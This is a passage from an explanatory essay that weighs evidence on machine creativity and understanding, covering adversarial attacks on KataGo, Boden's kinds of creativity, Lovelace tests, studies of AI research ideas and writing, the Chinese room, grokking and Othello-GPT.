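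Four players is a very small sample, and some of their improvement may have come from practice with this sort of puzzle. But the grandmasters improved on positions whose solutions they had not seen, so memorising cannot explain the gain. The result is modest evidence that AlphaZero has learnt something about chess that applies across positions and that people can understand.

### A ring of stones that KataGo misjudges

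The best evidence against machines' grasp of Go comes from KataGo, a free program built on the methods of AlphaGo Zero and stronger than any human. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang et al., 2022) describes a second program trained solely to beat it. This attacker won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, yet it plays ordinary Go badly. It lures KataGo into forming a ring of connected stones around one of the attacker's groups, then slowly surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo treats the ring as safe until the stones can no longer be saved, and loses a huge group.

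More search did not fix the weakness. The attacker could still beat KataGo when KataGo ran ten million simulations for each move. This is not very surprising, because the search uses the networks to select and evaluate lines of play, and the networks are wrong about the ring. One of Wang's co-authors, a strong amateur player, learnt the trick and won convincingly against several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

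KataGo's developer tried to repair the weakness by adding positions from such games to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested the results. A new attacker won 65 per cent of its games against the version of December 2023, which ran 4,096 simulations a move. After the developer added more examples, another attacker used a larger, oblong ring to win 56 per cent against the version of May 2024, even when KataGo ran 65,536 simulations a move. The lower win rates suggest that the training helped, but it apparently taught KataGo to avoid particular kinds of ring without correcting how it judged rings in general.

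Telling when the opponent can capture a group is part of the ability under test, not an auxiliary factor. KataGo also had plenty of time to compute. Critics can point to positions that its method gets wrong, so their objection that it doesn't fully grasp capture is fair.

KataGo may still have intuition despite this weakness. Kahneman and Klein's conditions imply that intuition fails in situations the expert has had no chance to learn, and huge rings hardly ever occur in normal play. People have blind spots too, and centuries of professional play had left them unprepared for move 37. We can't easily compare the number of blind spots, because Wang's attacker learnt by playing millions of games against a fixed opponent, whereas a professional would learn from the games. But human players corrected some of their mistakes by studying the machines' games, while KataGo kept losing to new rings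 after training on the old ones. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* describes all of these positions as easy for a human to handle correctly, since a person who has never seen such a ring can still count the empty points next to it.

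## Creativity: definitions, tests and results

Lee Sedol called AlphaGo creative because of one move, but under Hassabis's definition AlphaGo could have counted as creative even if that move had been terrible. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, psychologists who define creativity usually require a creative idea to be good as well as new, though some call the second requirement usefulness, fit or worth. In 2012 Mark Runco and Garrett Jaeger traced the history of this "standard definition", which they stated as follows: "Creativity requires both originality and effectiveness."

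The second condition excludes nonsense. Random typing, for example, produces many strings that are new but useless.

### Schoenberg and a program that imitated Bach

Two cases from music help show what different definitions of creativity include. In about 1908 the Viennese composer Arnold Schoenberg began writing music without a home key, the key that a conventional piece leaves and returns to. In the 1980s the American composer David Cope began work on Experiments in Musical Intelligence, or "Emmy", a program that wrote new pieces in the styles of dead composers. Emmy cut a composer's works into short fragments and recorded how each fragment led into the next. It also identified musical patterns that recurred in several works. It then joined fragments in a new order that was consistent with the connections it had recorded.

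In 1997, an audience at the University of Oregon heard a piece by Bach and two imitations, one by the computer program Emmy and one by Steve Larson, who taught music theory there. The audience thought Emmy's piece was the real Bach and Larson's was the computer's.

Emmy's piece meets the standard definition of creativity because it was new and did what it was meant to do. The definition is harder to apply to Schoenberg's second string quartet. When it premiered in Vienna in December 1908, part of the audience jeered, and anyone who judged its effectiveness by that evening would have concluded that it didn't meet the definition. The definition doesn't specify who decides whether a work is effective, or when. Still, a machine can clearly meet it or fail to, and at least one had met it by 1997.

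Douglas Hofstadter had expected otherwise. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* he asked whether a program would ever write beautiful music and answered "Yes, but not soon". He added that a program that could write as Chopin or Bach did "would have to wander around the world on its own" and feel every moment of its life. Like his prediction about chess, this was a claim about how a program could succeed, and Emmy composed without any such experience. Hofstadter told *The New York Times* in 1997 that he took some comfort because Emmy only imitated existing styles. He also feared that music might be "much less than I ever thought it was".

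### Boden's distinctions

In *The Creative Mind* (1990), the philosopher and cognitive scientist Margaret Boden distinguished ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that nobody has had before. A girl who works out for herself a theorem that Euclid knew is creative only in the first sense. Boden considered the first sense more basic because it concerns what happened in the girl's mind, while the second depends on whether anyone had the idea before her.

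It is hard to check whether a language model is creative in either sense. We can ask the girl's teacher what the girl has read, but a language model has learnt from trillions of words, and most companies do not publish their training data. A model's idea may be a close paraphrase of a paper the user has never heard of.

Boden also divided creativity by how an idea relates to existing ones. Combination joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as a poetic image does. Exploration finds something new within the rules of an established style or field. Transformation changes one of those rules, so that people can have ideas that were impossible before. One of Boden's examples is Schoenberg, who dropped the home key. Emmy combined fragments and explored Bach's style, but changed none of its rules. AlphaGo's move 37 was also exploration, since it broke a convention about good play but no rule of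 Go.

Machines have achieved the first two of Boden's three kinds of creativity, combination and exploration. She didn't think the third, transformation, was beyond them, because a program can change its own rules at random and keep the changes that work. She thought the difficulty was getting the program to recognise which changes were worth keeping. She held that whether a computer could "really" be creative is partly a philosophical puzzle about meaning and partly a decision about how far we want to admit machines to our moral community, and not a scientific question.

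Judging whether a result is a transformation can be hard because it requires knowing the old rules. Cope wrote Emmy's procedure, so he could say exactly what it could not produce, but nobody has a comparable list of what a language model cannot produce.

### Surprise, as a patent examiner would judge it

Boden also required a creative idea to be surprising, and the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton made this requirement more exact by borrowing from patent law. The US Patent Office grants a patent only if an invention is new, useful and not obvious. Simonton's *Taking the U.S. Patent Office Criteria Seriously* (2012) turned these criteria into scores for novelty, utility and surprise, and proposed multiplying them, so that an idea that scores zero on any one is not creative at all. UCF's psychology textbook *Thinking and Intelligence* calls an adaptation of the patent criteria probably the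 best definition of creativity available.

In patent law, an invention is obvious if a person of ordinary skill in the field would have thought of it. This is a better standard for creativity than the surprise Turing appealed to in 1950, which came from his own hasty arithmetic. It compares an idea with what competent people could have expected, and so excludes surprise that comes from ignorance of the subject. A machine can pass or fail this test. Schoenberg would score very high and Emmy rather low, since a specialist would expect a Bach imitation to sound like Bach.

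### Definitions that look at the maker

Some definitions of creativity set conditions on the maker as well as the work. The philosopher Berys Gaut argued in 2010 that creativity involves agency, because the earth's crust can produce a new and valuable diamond but we don't call it creative. Jefferson had set a stricter condition in 1949, that a sonnet must come from "thoughts and emotions felt".

Runco, who helped give the standard definition of creativity its name, writes in *Updating the Standard Definition of Creativity to Account for the Artificial Creativity of AI* (2023) that recent developments in AI "compel an update". He would add authenticity and intentionality, which he considers the most useful additions for telling human from machine creativity. He grants that AI output can be original and effective, but says it "lacks the authenticity and intentionality that is apparent in human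 creativity", and he proposes to call it artificial creativity. His claim is about present systems, but he does not indicate what would satisfy him that a machine had these qualities.

This is an especially clear case of someone revising a standard after a machine has met it, and Runco is open about his reason. Still, his revision has some merit. When all the candidates were people, nobody needed to write "on purpose" into the definition, and a new kind of case can show that a definition was incomplete from the start. Gaut's argument also came well before chatbots, so the condition wasn't invented to exclude them.

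We can test such an addition by applying it to people. Schoenberg meets both of Runco's conditions, intention and authenticity. Larson's imitation was certainly intentional, but it is hard to see how a piece written to pass for Bach could be an authentic expression of Larson. If his piece was creative anyway, creativity doesn't require authenticity. If it wasn't, then much commissioned, ghostwritten and imitative human work isn't creative either. Intention is the better condition because it distinguishes Larson, who was trying to write a good piece, from Emmy, which wasn't trying to do anything.

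Whether a machine could meet the condition of intention depends on what "intention" means. If it means working towards a goal, rejecting drafts that don't serve it and giving relevant reasons for rejecting them, an examiner can test for it with questions like those in Turing's imagined oral examination. Current models do a fair amount of this. If it means that the maker must feel or mean something in a way that behaviour can't reveal, nothing a machine produces could count as evidence for or against it. The condition might still be right in this form, but a critic who holds it is relying on a theory of consciousness and shouldn't present it as a finding about machines' poems.

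The philosopher Sean Dorrance Kelly instead ties creativity to the community. In a 2019 essay in *MIT Technology Review*, he argued that human creative achievement, because it is socially embedded, "will not succumb to advances in artificial intelligence". Kelly considers Schoenberg an innovator because people could see in his music a vision of what the world should be, as well as a new way of composing. The composer need not have had this vision consciously in mind, but we must be able to interpret the work as a response to the needs of its time. Kelly thinks it would be a mistake to interpret a machine's composition that way.

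Kelly qualifies the "never", adding that the claim "is not absolute" and depends on the norms we allow to govern our culture. A machine could meet the recognition requirement, since Go professionals did take up AlphaGo's ideas, as anyone can check in the records of their games. The other requirement excludes machines whatever their work is like, because on Kelly's view it would be a mistake to read that work as a response to anything.

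A reasonable defence of Kelly is that knowing where a work came from can properly affect how we judge the achievement. When a painting sold as a Vermeer turns out to be a 1930s forgery, we change our minds about what its painter achieved, although the paint is the same. But Kelly is describing the sort of creativity that changes a culture, which Larson and nearly every other working composer also lack.

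### The Lovelace Test

Selmer Bringsjord, Paul Bello and David Ferrucci took a different approach in 2001, in the same paper that called Turing's reply to Lovelace incompetent. They wanted a test of whether a machine originates anything. In their Lovelace Test, an artificial agent designed by some person passes if it meets these conditions:

1. The agent produces an output, such as a story.
2. The output is not a fluke caused by faulty hardware, and the agent can repeat the process that led to it.
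3. The designer, or someone with the designer's knowledge and resources, cannot explain how the agent produced the output by appealing to its architecture, its stored knowledge and its core functions.

Bringsjord and Ferrucci had themselves built BRUTUS, a program that wrote short stories about betrayal. BRUTUS fails the test because they could explain how it produced every sentence. Emmy also fails, because Cope knew how it chose and joined its fragments. The second condition also rules out Deep Blue's random rook move, which baffled Kasparov but came from a bug.

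Neural networks make the third condition much harder to apply. Their designers can explain any output in general terms, by saying that training adjusted the connections and the connections produced the output. If that counts as an explanation, every network fails the test. If the designers have to explain why the network wrote a particular sentence, they usually can't, so almost everything a large network produces passes. The test does not require the output to be good, so a clumsy limerick would pass, and so would KataGo's blunders with rings of stones.

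The test may also make creativity depend on the observer's ignorance. Suppose a network writes a story in March that its designers can't explain, and in June they develop a technique that lets them explain it. By this test, the network was creative in March but not in June, although neither it nor the story has changed. Bringsjord and colleagues partly guard against this by giving the designer time and resources to find an explanation. This rules out failures caused by haste or carelessness, but not those caused by the limits of what anyone in the field knows at the time.

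The test doesn't strictly apply to Schoenberg, because people do not have designers in the relevant sense. If we extend it to him, his creativity would last only until neuroscientists could explain how his brain produced the quartet, and few people would accept that. A defender could reply that the test requires the work to be inexplicable in principle. But a digital computer's output always has some explanation in its program and inputs, so this reading turns the test back into the claim that no such machine can ever originate anything.

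In 2014 the computer scientist Mark Riedl proposed a replacement, Lovelace 2.0, that doesn't involve the designer. A human evaluator chooses a type of work and a set of requirements in ordinary language. A referee checks that an average person could meet them. The machine then produces the work, and the evaluator decides whether it is a valid example and meets every requirement. After each success, the evaluator makes the next request harder. The machine's score is the number of rounds it passes, averaged over many evaluators. Riedl's example of a request was for a story in which a boy falls in love with a girl, aliens abduct the boy, and the girl saves the world with the help of a talking cat.

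Riedl wrote that no story generator of the time could pass the Lovelace 2.0 test, a fair claim that left open whether later ones could. Current language models can write his example, a story with a talking cat, in seconds. Emmy, David Cope's composing program, would fail as soon as it was asked for anything other than an imitation of the composers in its database.

Lovelace 2.0 is a sensible test because anyone can run it and the machine can clearly fail. But it measures something narrower than creativity, since a conventional story can satisfy all the evaluator's requirements. A machine that does well has shown that it can flexibly make things to order when the person ordering them doesn't know how to make them.

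### Divergent-thinking tests

Psychologists usually test one part of creativity, the ability to think of many different ideas. In 2023 Mika Koivisto and Simone Grassini asked 256 people and three chatbots for unusual uses of a rope, a box, a pencil and a candle. The chatbots scored higher on average, largely because many people gave some dull answers and the chatbots seldom did. The best human ideas matched or beat the chatbots' best. The word "still" in the paper's title, *Best humans still outperform artificial intelligence in a creative divergent thinking task*, limits the claim to the chatbots of 2023.

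A much larger comparison, *Divergent creativity in humans and large language models*, by Antoine Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues, tested models against 100,000 people on a simpler task, naming ten nouns as different from one another as possible. A program calculated the average distance in meaning between the nouns, estimated from how people use the words in a large body of text. "Cat" is closer to "dog" than to "algebra", for example. GPT-4 scored above the human average, but the better half of the participants outscored every model tested, and the gap was wider for the top tenth.

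This task is a weak test of a machine's creativity. People's scores correlate with their performance on other creative tasks, but a language model learns from statistics about how words occur together, and the scoring uses the same kind of statistics. A program that drew nouns at random from a dictionary would probably do well too. The standard definition of creativity requires effectiveness, and a list of nouns has little.

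Each of GPT-4's lists was varied, but the lists resembled one another, which the scores don't reflect. GPT-4 included "microscope" in about 70 per cent of its lists, while the most common human choice, "car", appeared in little more than one per cent of human lists.

### Research ideas, before and after someone tried them

A test with real experts and real problems is more informative, and Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto of Stanford published one in 2024. They recruited more than a hundred researchers in natural language processing. Forty-nine each wrote a research proposal on one of seven topics, such as reducing bias or getting a model to report its uncertainty. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, working with a system that retrieved related papers, wrote proposals on the same topics. Si and colleagues put all the proposals into a uniform style, and 79 researchers reviewed them without knowing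 which ones Claude had written.

On a scale of 1 to 10, the reviewers gave the AI proposals an average of 5.64 for novelty and the human ones 4.84, a statistically significant difference. They rated the AI ideas slightly less feasible, but that difference could have been due to chance. The human proposals may not have been their authors' best work, since most authors came up with an idea on the spot and, on average, ranked it only slightly above the middle of their past ideas.

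Reviewers may also judge an idea to be new because they haven't read the work it came from. In 2025 Tarun Gupta and Danish Pruthi asked 13 experts to search for the sources of 50 AI-written research documents. The experts found that 24 per cent of the documents either paraphrased the methods of existing work or borrowed heavily from it.

Si and colleagues then tested whether the ideas worked. They randomly assigned 43 researchers to carry out either a human or an AI idea. Each researcher spent more than a hundred hours on the idea and wrote a short paper, which other researchers reviewed blind. Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on every measure, including novelty, excitement and effectiveness. The AI ideas lost their lead, and the human ideas finished slightly ahead on several measures.

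So the AI proposals were better at seeming original than at being useful, and under the standard definition they deserved less credit for creativity than the first study suggested. But the human ideas weren't clearly better at the end, because with only 43 projects, the final differences between the two groups were too small to distinguish from chance. The result shows the danger of judging creativity from a proposal, but the system dates from 2024, so the result is weak evidence about the ideas of current models.

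### Whether readers prefer expert prose

No experiment can settle whether a literary idea works, so the evidence has to come from readers. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (2025), Tuhin Chakrabarty, Jane Ginsburg and Paramveer Dhillon had three AI systems and writers from leading creative-writing programmes imitate fifty award-winning authors in excerpts of up to 450 words. Then 159 readers, some trained writers and some members of the public, compared the excerpts in pairs. They didn't know which were by AI, which matters because an "AI" label alone can lower ratings.

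At first, Chakrabarty and colleagues gave the AI systems only instructions and examples. Expert readers strongly preferred the human writing, and their odds of choosing the AI excerpt for quality were about an eighth of their odds of choosing the human one. The other readers were divided. After the researchers trained ChatGPT further on the complete works of individual authors, the experts' odds of choosing the AI excerpt were nearly twice their odds of choosing the human one for quality, and about eight times for faithfulness to the author's style. The training and writing cost a median of $81 per author.

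In the first round, AI prose was no match for an expert's. That was true of the systems as people normally used them, but it would have been wrong to conclude the same about a model of the same kind after more training. The extra training isn't an auxiliary factor like a confusing question, because it supplied much of the knowledge of style that the task required, though the human writers had also learnt their authors' styles by reading.

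Because the task was imitation, these excerpts are closer to Emmy's Bach than to Schoenberg. They are evidence that a model can explore an existing style well enough to please experts for a page. They don't show whether it could sustain a novel or develop a style that other writers would want to imitate.

### How alike the outputs are

GPT-4's tendency to favour microscopes was part of a general pattern. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Liwei Jiang and colleagues collected about 26,000 real requests that have no single right answer, and studied more than seventy language models' responses to such requests. In one experiment, each model answered each request fifty times, with settings that allow plenty of random variation. For 79 per cent of the requests, the answers had an average similarity above 0.8, on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning.

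Different companies' models also gave similar answers. When Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, nearly all of the 1,250 answers compared time to a river or a weaver.

People also compare time to a river, so this result needs a human baseline. Emily Wenger and Yoed Kenett (2025) gave standard creativity tests to people and to a range of models. The models' answers were much more like one another than the people's were, even after Wenger and Kenett allowed for differences in how the answers were structured.

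A reader may find a story from one model original, but would find it less so after reading the same story from six other models. Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser found a related effect in 2024, when they let some writers of very short stories use ideas from GPT-4. Readers thought these stories were more creative than those people wrote alone, but the stories were also more similar to each other.

The sameness of models' writing may still reflect what they usually do more than what they can do. In a 2025 paper on verbalized sampling, researchers asked a model for several responses along with the probability of each, instead of one response, and the variety of its creative writing rose by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1. The researchers attribute the sameness to the later stages of training, in which people rate answers and tend to favour familiar ones. But someone has to ask the models for more varied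 work, while human writers seldom need to be told to avoid writing what everyone else is writing.

### Judging what is worth doing

Boden saw that a machine that produces thousands of ideas also has to pick out the good ones. Si and colleagues had their system generate 4,000 ideas on each topic, and only about 200 were distinct. The system was also poor at ranking them. The summary *When LLMs Propose Research Ideas* describes Claude's evaluations of proposals as "less compelling" than the proposals. Its best ranking method agreed with the human reviewers about 53 per cent of the time, but the reviewers agreed with one another only about 56 per cent of the time, so their judgments were an unreliable standard.

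Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tried to build a firmer one for research on AI safety. They used Claude Opus 4.6 to write 135 research proposals, three for each of 45 questions, and recruited ten safety researchers with between six months and four years of experience. Four researchers independently scored each proposal from 1 to 5, and had about six minutes for each. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

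The first scores were nearly useless as a standard, because when one researcher preferred one proposal to another, other researchers agreed only 53 per cent of the time. Recordings of the discussions showed that 17 per cent of the disagreements came from one researcher misreading the proposal, 23 per cent from different expectations about what would work, and 21 per cent from different views of how much importance, novelty and practicality should count.

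Baig and colleagues therefore kept only pairs in which a researcher was strongly confident after the discussion and had scored the two proposals at least two points apart. This left 92 pairs. To estimate how well a person would do, they compared the labels with scores from researchers who had not taken part in the same discussion, and got 77 per cent. A stricter comparison, with another researcher who had scored both proposals, gave 83 per cent but covered only 50 of the pairs.

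The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the labels 60 per cent of the time, and the worst about 41 per cent. Guessing would score 50 per cent. With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten points either way, so Fable 5 was only narrowly better than chance and the ranking of the models means little. Fable 5 did better with more time to reason, scoring 48 per cent at its lowest effort setting and 60 per cent at its highest.

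Auxiliary factors may explain some of the gap. Changing the order of the proposals could shift the models' stated preference by up to 25 percentage points. Baig and colleagues averaged over both orders, but the models most affected by order still tended to score worst.

When both proposals in a pair answered the same question, models often concentrated on how well each answered it, even though they had seen the instructions telling researchers not to. Baig and colleagues report that Fable 5 scored 69 per cent on the 74 pairs drawn from different questions. If that figure comes from the same runs as its overall 60 per cent, Fable 5 must have matched the experts on only about a quarter of the other 18 pairs. Guessing would match them on about half, so Fable 5 seems to have been applying the wrong standard. Removing the question raised models' scores on these pairs by 17 points.

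Baig and colleagues note that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance at predicting which safety proposals these researchers prefer, although both were among the leading models on general tests of how well AI agents carry out tasks.

Predicting the researchers' preferences differs from judging well. If a model disagreed with them because it had seen something they had missed, TASTE would record an error. Many Go professionals would have marked move 37 as a mistake, but the game showed that it wasn't one. Nobody has carried out the proposals in the 92 pairs to see which of each pair turned out better. A human standard is reasonable here because Baig and colleagues want to know whether a model could stand in for a researcher's feedback, so the comparison isn't anthropocentric bias. It would be biased to treat the 60 per cent as proof that the model has no judgment of its own.

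Other measures of taste have different weaknesses. *TastyBench*, a 2025 project, asked models to predict how quickly papers would gather citations. The models did badly, but the researchers suspected that citations are a flawed measure of quality. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compares more than 90,000 AI proposals, based on the literature up to the end of 2025, with what researchers in four fields published in 2026. The proposals fell well short of the human research, more because they lacked the concrete approaches researchers went on to use than because they missed the directions researchers were working in. But this measure would count a brilliant idea against the model if no human had it in 2026.

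## Understanding: what it would take for a machine to have it

Critics who accept that a machine has written a good story or found a good move often add that it didn't understand what it was doing. Whether they are right depends on what they mean by "understanding". People use the word for at least four things, and a machine may have one without the others.

### Four things called understanding

An examiner can test whether someone knows when high water will be at Dover tomorrow by asking them. But a printed tide table also lists the right time, and nobody thinks it understands the tides.

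A harder test is to change the circumstances. If the Moon were twice as far away, its effect on the tides would fall to about an eighth, because the effect weakens with the cube of the distance. Somebody who had only memorised the tide table couldn't work this out. An examiner can also test for this ability, if the candidate hasn't met the altered case before. In Turing's imagined oral examination, the examiner does this by changing the sonnet's summer's day to a winter's day.

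A person who can answer such a question usually has some model of the Moon, the Earth and the sea in mind, and derives the answer from it. We mostly have to infer this from what the person says. Researchers can test a neural network more directly by reading its internal activity, altering it, and checking whether the answers change as they should if the network were using a model. They can also train the network briefly on a related task, which it should learn quickly if it already has the right model.

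Some people use "understanding" to mean the conscious experience of something making sense. There is no accepted test for this. We normally take people's word that they have had the experience, but a language model has learnt from many descriptions of it and could produce one whether or not it had ever had it. Even in people, the experience is a poor guide to other aspects of understanding. Many of us feel that we understand how a zip works until we are asked to explain it.

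### The Chinese room

John Searle made the most famous argument that a machine could answer perfectly and understand nothing. (His example of a man who wins at chess without knowing it was a later version.) He was responding to programs that Roger Schank and his colleagues had written at Yale to answer questions about short stories. Given a story in which a man orders a hamburger, finds it burnt and storms out without paying, such a program could answer that he didn't eat it, although the story never says so. Some researchers held that a suitable program literally understands the story, a view Searle called "strong AI". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* contrasts it with "weak AI", the view that computers only simulate thought but are useful for studying it.

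Searle (1980), in *Minds, brains, and programs*, imagined himself locked in a room. He knows no Chinese. People outside pass in sheets of Chinese writing, and a rulebook in English tells him which characters to pass out in return, identifying them only by their shapes. The rules are so good that his answers look like a native speaker's. The argument goes as follows:

1. A computer program consists of rules for handling symbols by their shape alone.
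2. By following the rulebook, the man does everything that a computer running the program would do.
3. The man does not understand Chinese.
4. So running the program is not enough for understanding Chinese. Since it made no difference which program the rulebook contained, no program is enough.

Searle also assumed that intentionality, the property thoughts have of being about something, is "a product of causal features of the brain". He concluded that an attempt to create it artificially "could not succeed just by designing programs" but would have to duplicate the brain's causal powers. This is an objection to the method only, since he thought that the brain is itself a machine and that people might in principle build another one that thinks.

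The systems reply is that the man is only one part of a system that includes the rulebook and his notes, and that the whole system understands. Gilestro, in *The Mimicry Trap*, supports this with evidence from neurobiology. No single region of the brain understands language. Broca's area, for instance, processes grammar without access to meaning. If a system could understand language only when each of its parts did, people wouldn't understand it either.

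Searle answered the systems reply by supposing that the man memorises the rulebook, does all the work in his head and leaves the room. The man is now the whole system, and he still doesn't understand Chinese. Gilestro's point about brain regions doesn't refute this version. But Searle's answer assumes that the man would know about any understanding of Chinese in his head. The split-brain patients Gilestro also mentions make that doubtful, since one half of the brain follows the instruction to walk while the half that controls speech doesn't know why. A defender can correctly reply that both halves are brain tissue, which is what Searle thinks matters. But the argument then rests on his premise about the brain, and the story about the man adds little.

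It is also hard to trust our intuitions about a man doing a language model's calculations by hand, because no one could finish them. To produce a single word, a model with 70 billion connection strengths carries out roughly 140 billion multiplications and additions. A person doing one a second would need more than 4,000 years.

Proponents of the robot reply accept that the man in the room lacks any connection between the symbols and the things they stand for, so they propose putting the computer in a robot with a camera and arms. Searle pointed out that this already concedes that handling symbols is not enough. He then imagined himself inside the robot. Some of the symbols he receives come from the camera and some he sends out move the arms, but he doesn't know this, and the Chinese word for "hamburger" still means nothing to him. This answer is about as good as his answer to the systems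 reply, because it again depends on what the man knows rather than what the robot knows.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, Searle's wider target was functionalism, which defines mental states by their causal roles rather than by what they are made of. He grants the room the first two kinds of understanding by giving it perfect answers, and its rulebook might well contain a model of how restaurants work. The understanding he says it lacks seems closest to conscious grasp. His argument therefore doesn't depend on how well a machine performs.

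### Block's look-up table

The philosopher Ned Block made the more limited claim in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the kind of information processing that produces it. His example was a machine like Shannon and McCarthy's, which looks up every reply in a vast table.

If the test lasts an hour, two people could type only a finite number of conversations in that time, so a team with unlimited patience could list all the sensible ones. The machine takes the judge's first remark, finds a listed conversation that begins with it, and types the next line. After each new remark it does the same with the whole conversation so far. It would reply sensibly to whatever the judge typed, and would have done so if the judge had typed something else. Yet it only matches strings, and any intelligence in its replies is that of the people who made the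 list. So two systems could be alike in everything they would say even though only one of them is intelligent.

Unlike Mays's gambler, Block's machine never fails within the hour, so a judge can't expose it by asking for more results.

*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a published reply, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner process, shows that it lacks intelligence. This argument has some merit, because the team wrote the list beforehand and so the machine can't, for example, discuss this morning's news. But plenty of intelligent people haven't seen the news either, and the list could include the answer they would give.

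### Systems that cannot be look-up tables

Nobody could build such a machine, as Copeland said of Shannon and McCarthy's table. With only ten sensible choices for each word, a hundred-word conversation could go 10^100 ways, and the observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms. Gilestro adds that language models are far smaller than the text they learn from. The largest version of Llama 2 learnt from nearly 30 tokens for each of its connection strengths, so it can't have stored all that text, let alone every conversation it might have.

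Beckmann and Queloz (2025), though, in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, cite research suggesting that language models can memorise pieces of their training text word for word, so a correct answer to a familiar question may be a kind of look-up. But a system that keeps answering questions unlike any it has seen must be working the answers out somehow, because a table of stored answers wouldn't cover them. Block's machine shows that good answers don't guarantee intelligence, but good answers to enough new questions are strong evidence that something other than a table produced them.

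They don't show what that something is. Rules of thumb fall between a table and a grasp of the principle. They work in many new cases but fail in others, as KataGo's judgment fails on a ring of stones. Researchers have to test a network on awkward cases or look inside it to find out which of these it uses.

### A network that learnt to add on a circle

On a clock, 9 + 5 = 2, because the hours start again after 12. Mathematicians call this modular addition. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a very small Transformer to do it on a clock with 113 hours, where 55 + 71 = 13. They showed it some of the possible sums with their answers but never gave it the rule. They also used weight decay, which penalises large connection strengths and favours simpler solutions.

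The network soon gave correct answers to all the sums it had seen but did badly on new ones, as one would expect if it had memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the examples, its accuracy on new sums rose sharply to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking.

Nanda and colleagues worked out what the network was doing by studying its connections. It treats each number as an angle, and to add *a* and *b* it combines their sines and cosines by a formula from school trigonometry:

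cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

Here *w* = 2π*k*/113, and *k* is how many times the numbers from 0 to 112 wind round the circle. The network then gives each possible answer *c* the score cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which is highest when *c* is right. It needs no separate step to wrap sums round at 113, because a full turn returns an angle to where it started.

With *k* = 1, the scores are too close together. For 55 + 71, the correct answer 13 scores 1, but 12 and 14 score 0.998. With *k* = 41, for example, 12 and 14 drop to −0.65, but 2 and 24 score 0.998. The network solves this by adding the scores from five values of *k*, since only the right answer scores highly on all of them.

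The general method formed well before the jump. At many points in training, Nanda and colleagues measured the general method alone by removing everything except the five frequencies, then measured the rest by removing only those frequencies. The general method improved steadily while the network was still failing on new sums. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) explains that "noise" from the memorised answers was interfering with the general method, and that the jump came as weight decay removed those answers. The memorised answers were thus an auxiliary factor, and anyone who judged the network by its answers halfway through training would have underrated its competence.

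*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of such research, describes an explanation in which the memorising and generalising parts of a network compete, and weight decay favours the more efficient part. The explanation correctly predicted that a network can also go back to memorising after it has learnt the general method.

This network has an internal model of its task, and the model explains its answers. But the model works only for a circle of 113 steps, whereas a child who understands a 12-hour clock can soon manage a 24-hour one.

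### The board inside Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players place black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. A player who traps a line of enemy discs between two of their own flips the trapped discs to their own colour. One move can change many squares, so a list of past moves doesn't directly show who holds which square. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a language model, Othello-GPT, on only such lists. It learnt to continue them with legal moves, even when the training data excluded every game that began with one particular move of the four possible openings, about a quarter of all possible games.

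Li and colleagues tested whether the model kept track of the board by training probes, small separate programs that predict the state of each square from the model's internal activity. Their best probes were wrong about as few as 1.7 per cent of squares. But these probes were themselves small neural networks, and simpler ones did badly, so a sceptic could suspect that the probes were partly working out the board state themselves.

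Nanda and two colleagues removed much of this doubt in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023). They trained the simple probes to classify each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of as black or white, and the probes then got nearly every square right. The model already represented the board in a simple form, but researchers had missed it because they looked for black and white, the labels people use.

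Both teams also altered the internal board, for example by flipping a disc, and the model then chose moves that were legal on the altered board but not on the real one. So the model uses its board to choose moves. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) found similar boards in seven language models, with up to 99 per cent accuracy. Othello-GPT seems to rely on its board less in the last few moves of a game, perhaps because rules of thumb take less computation when few squares are empty.

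### Whether an internal model is enough

Beckmann and Queloz treat understanding as a grasp of how things are connected and distinguish three kinds of it in language models. Conceptual understanding requires a single internal feature that stands for one thing under many descriptions. In Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, researchers found such a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, which responded to mentions of the bridge in several languages and to pictures of it. When they set the feature to ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model replied that it was the bridge. Understanding of the state of the world requires connecting such features into facts and keeping those facts up to date, as Othello-GPT does with its board. Principled understanding requires one compact method that covers many facts, like the method in the network that adds.

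These findings are strong evidence against the old complaint that language models only count which words tend to follow which, but they are less clearly evidence of understanding. Beckmann and Queloz consider a sceptic's objection that jet streams can be found in a climate model, although the model doesn't understand them. They reply that Othello-GPT's representation of the board has a simple format, seems to mirror the layout of the real board, and affects the moves. But a climate model also represents winds and temperatures explicitly, on a grid that mirrors the map, and changing them changes its forecast. It can even predict the effects of changed circumstances, such as a doubling of carbon dioxide, yet few people would say that it understands the weather.

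People who deny that a climate model understands the climate must require more than an internal model. They may require the system to have formed the model for itself, which Othello-GPT did and a climate model did not. They may also require breadth, such as the ability to tell someone what to wear in the rain, which a current chatbot has and a climate model lacks. Both requirements can be tested, and only people who require conscious understanding return to Searle's objection.

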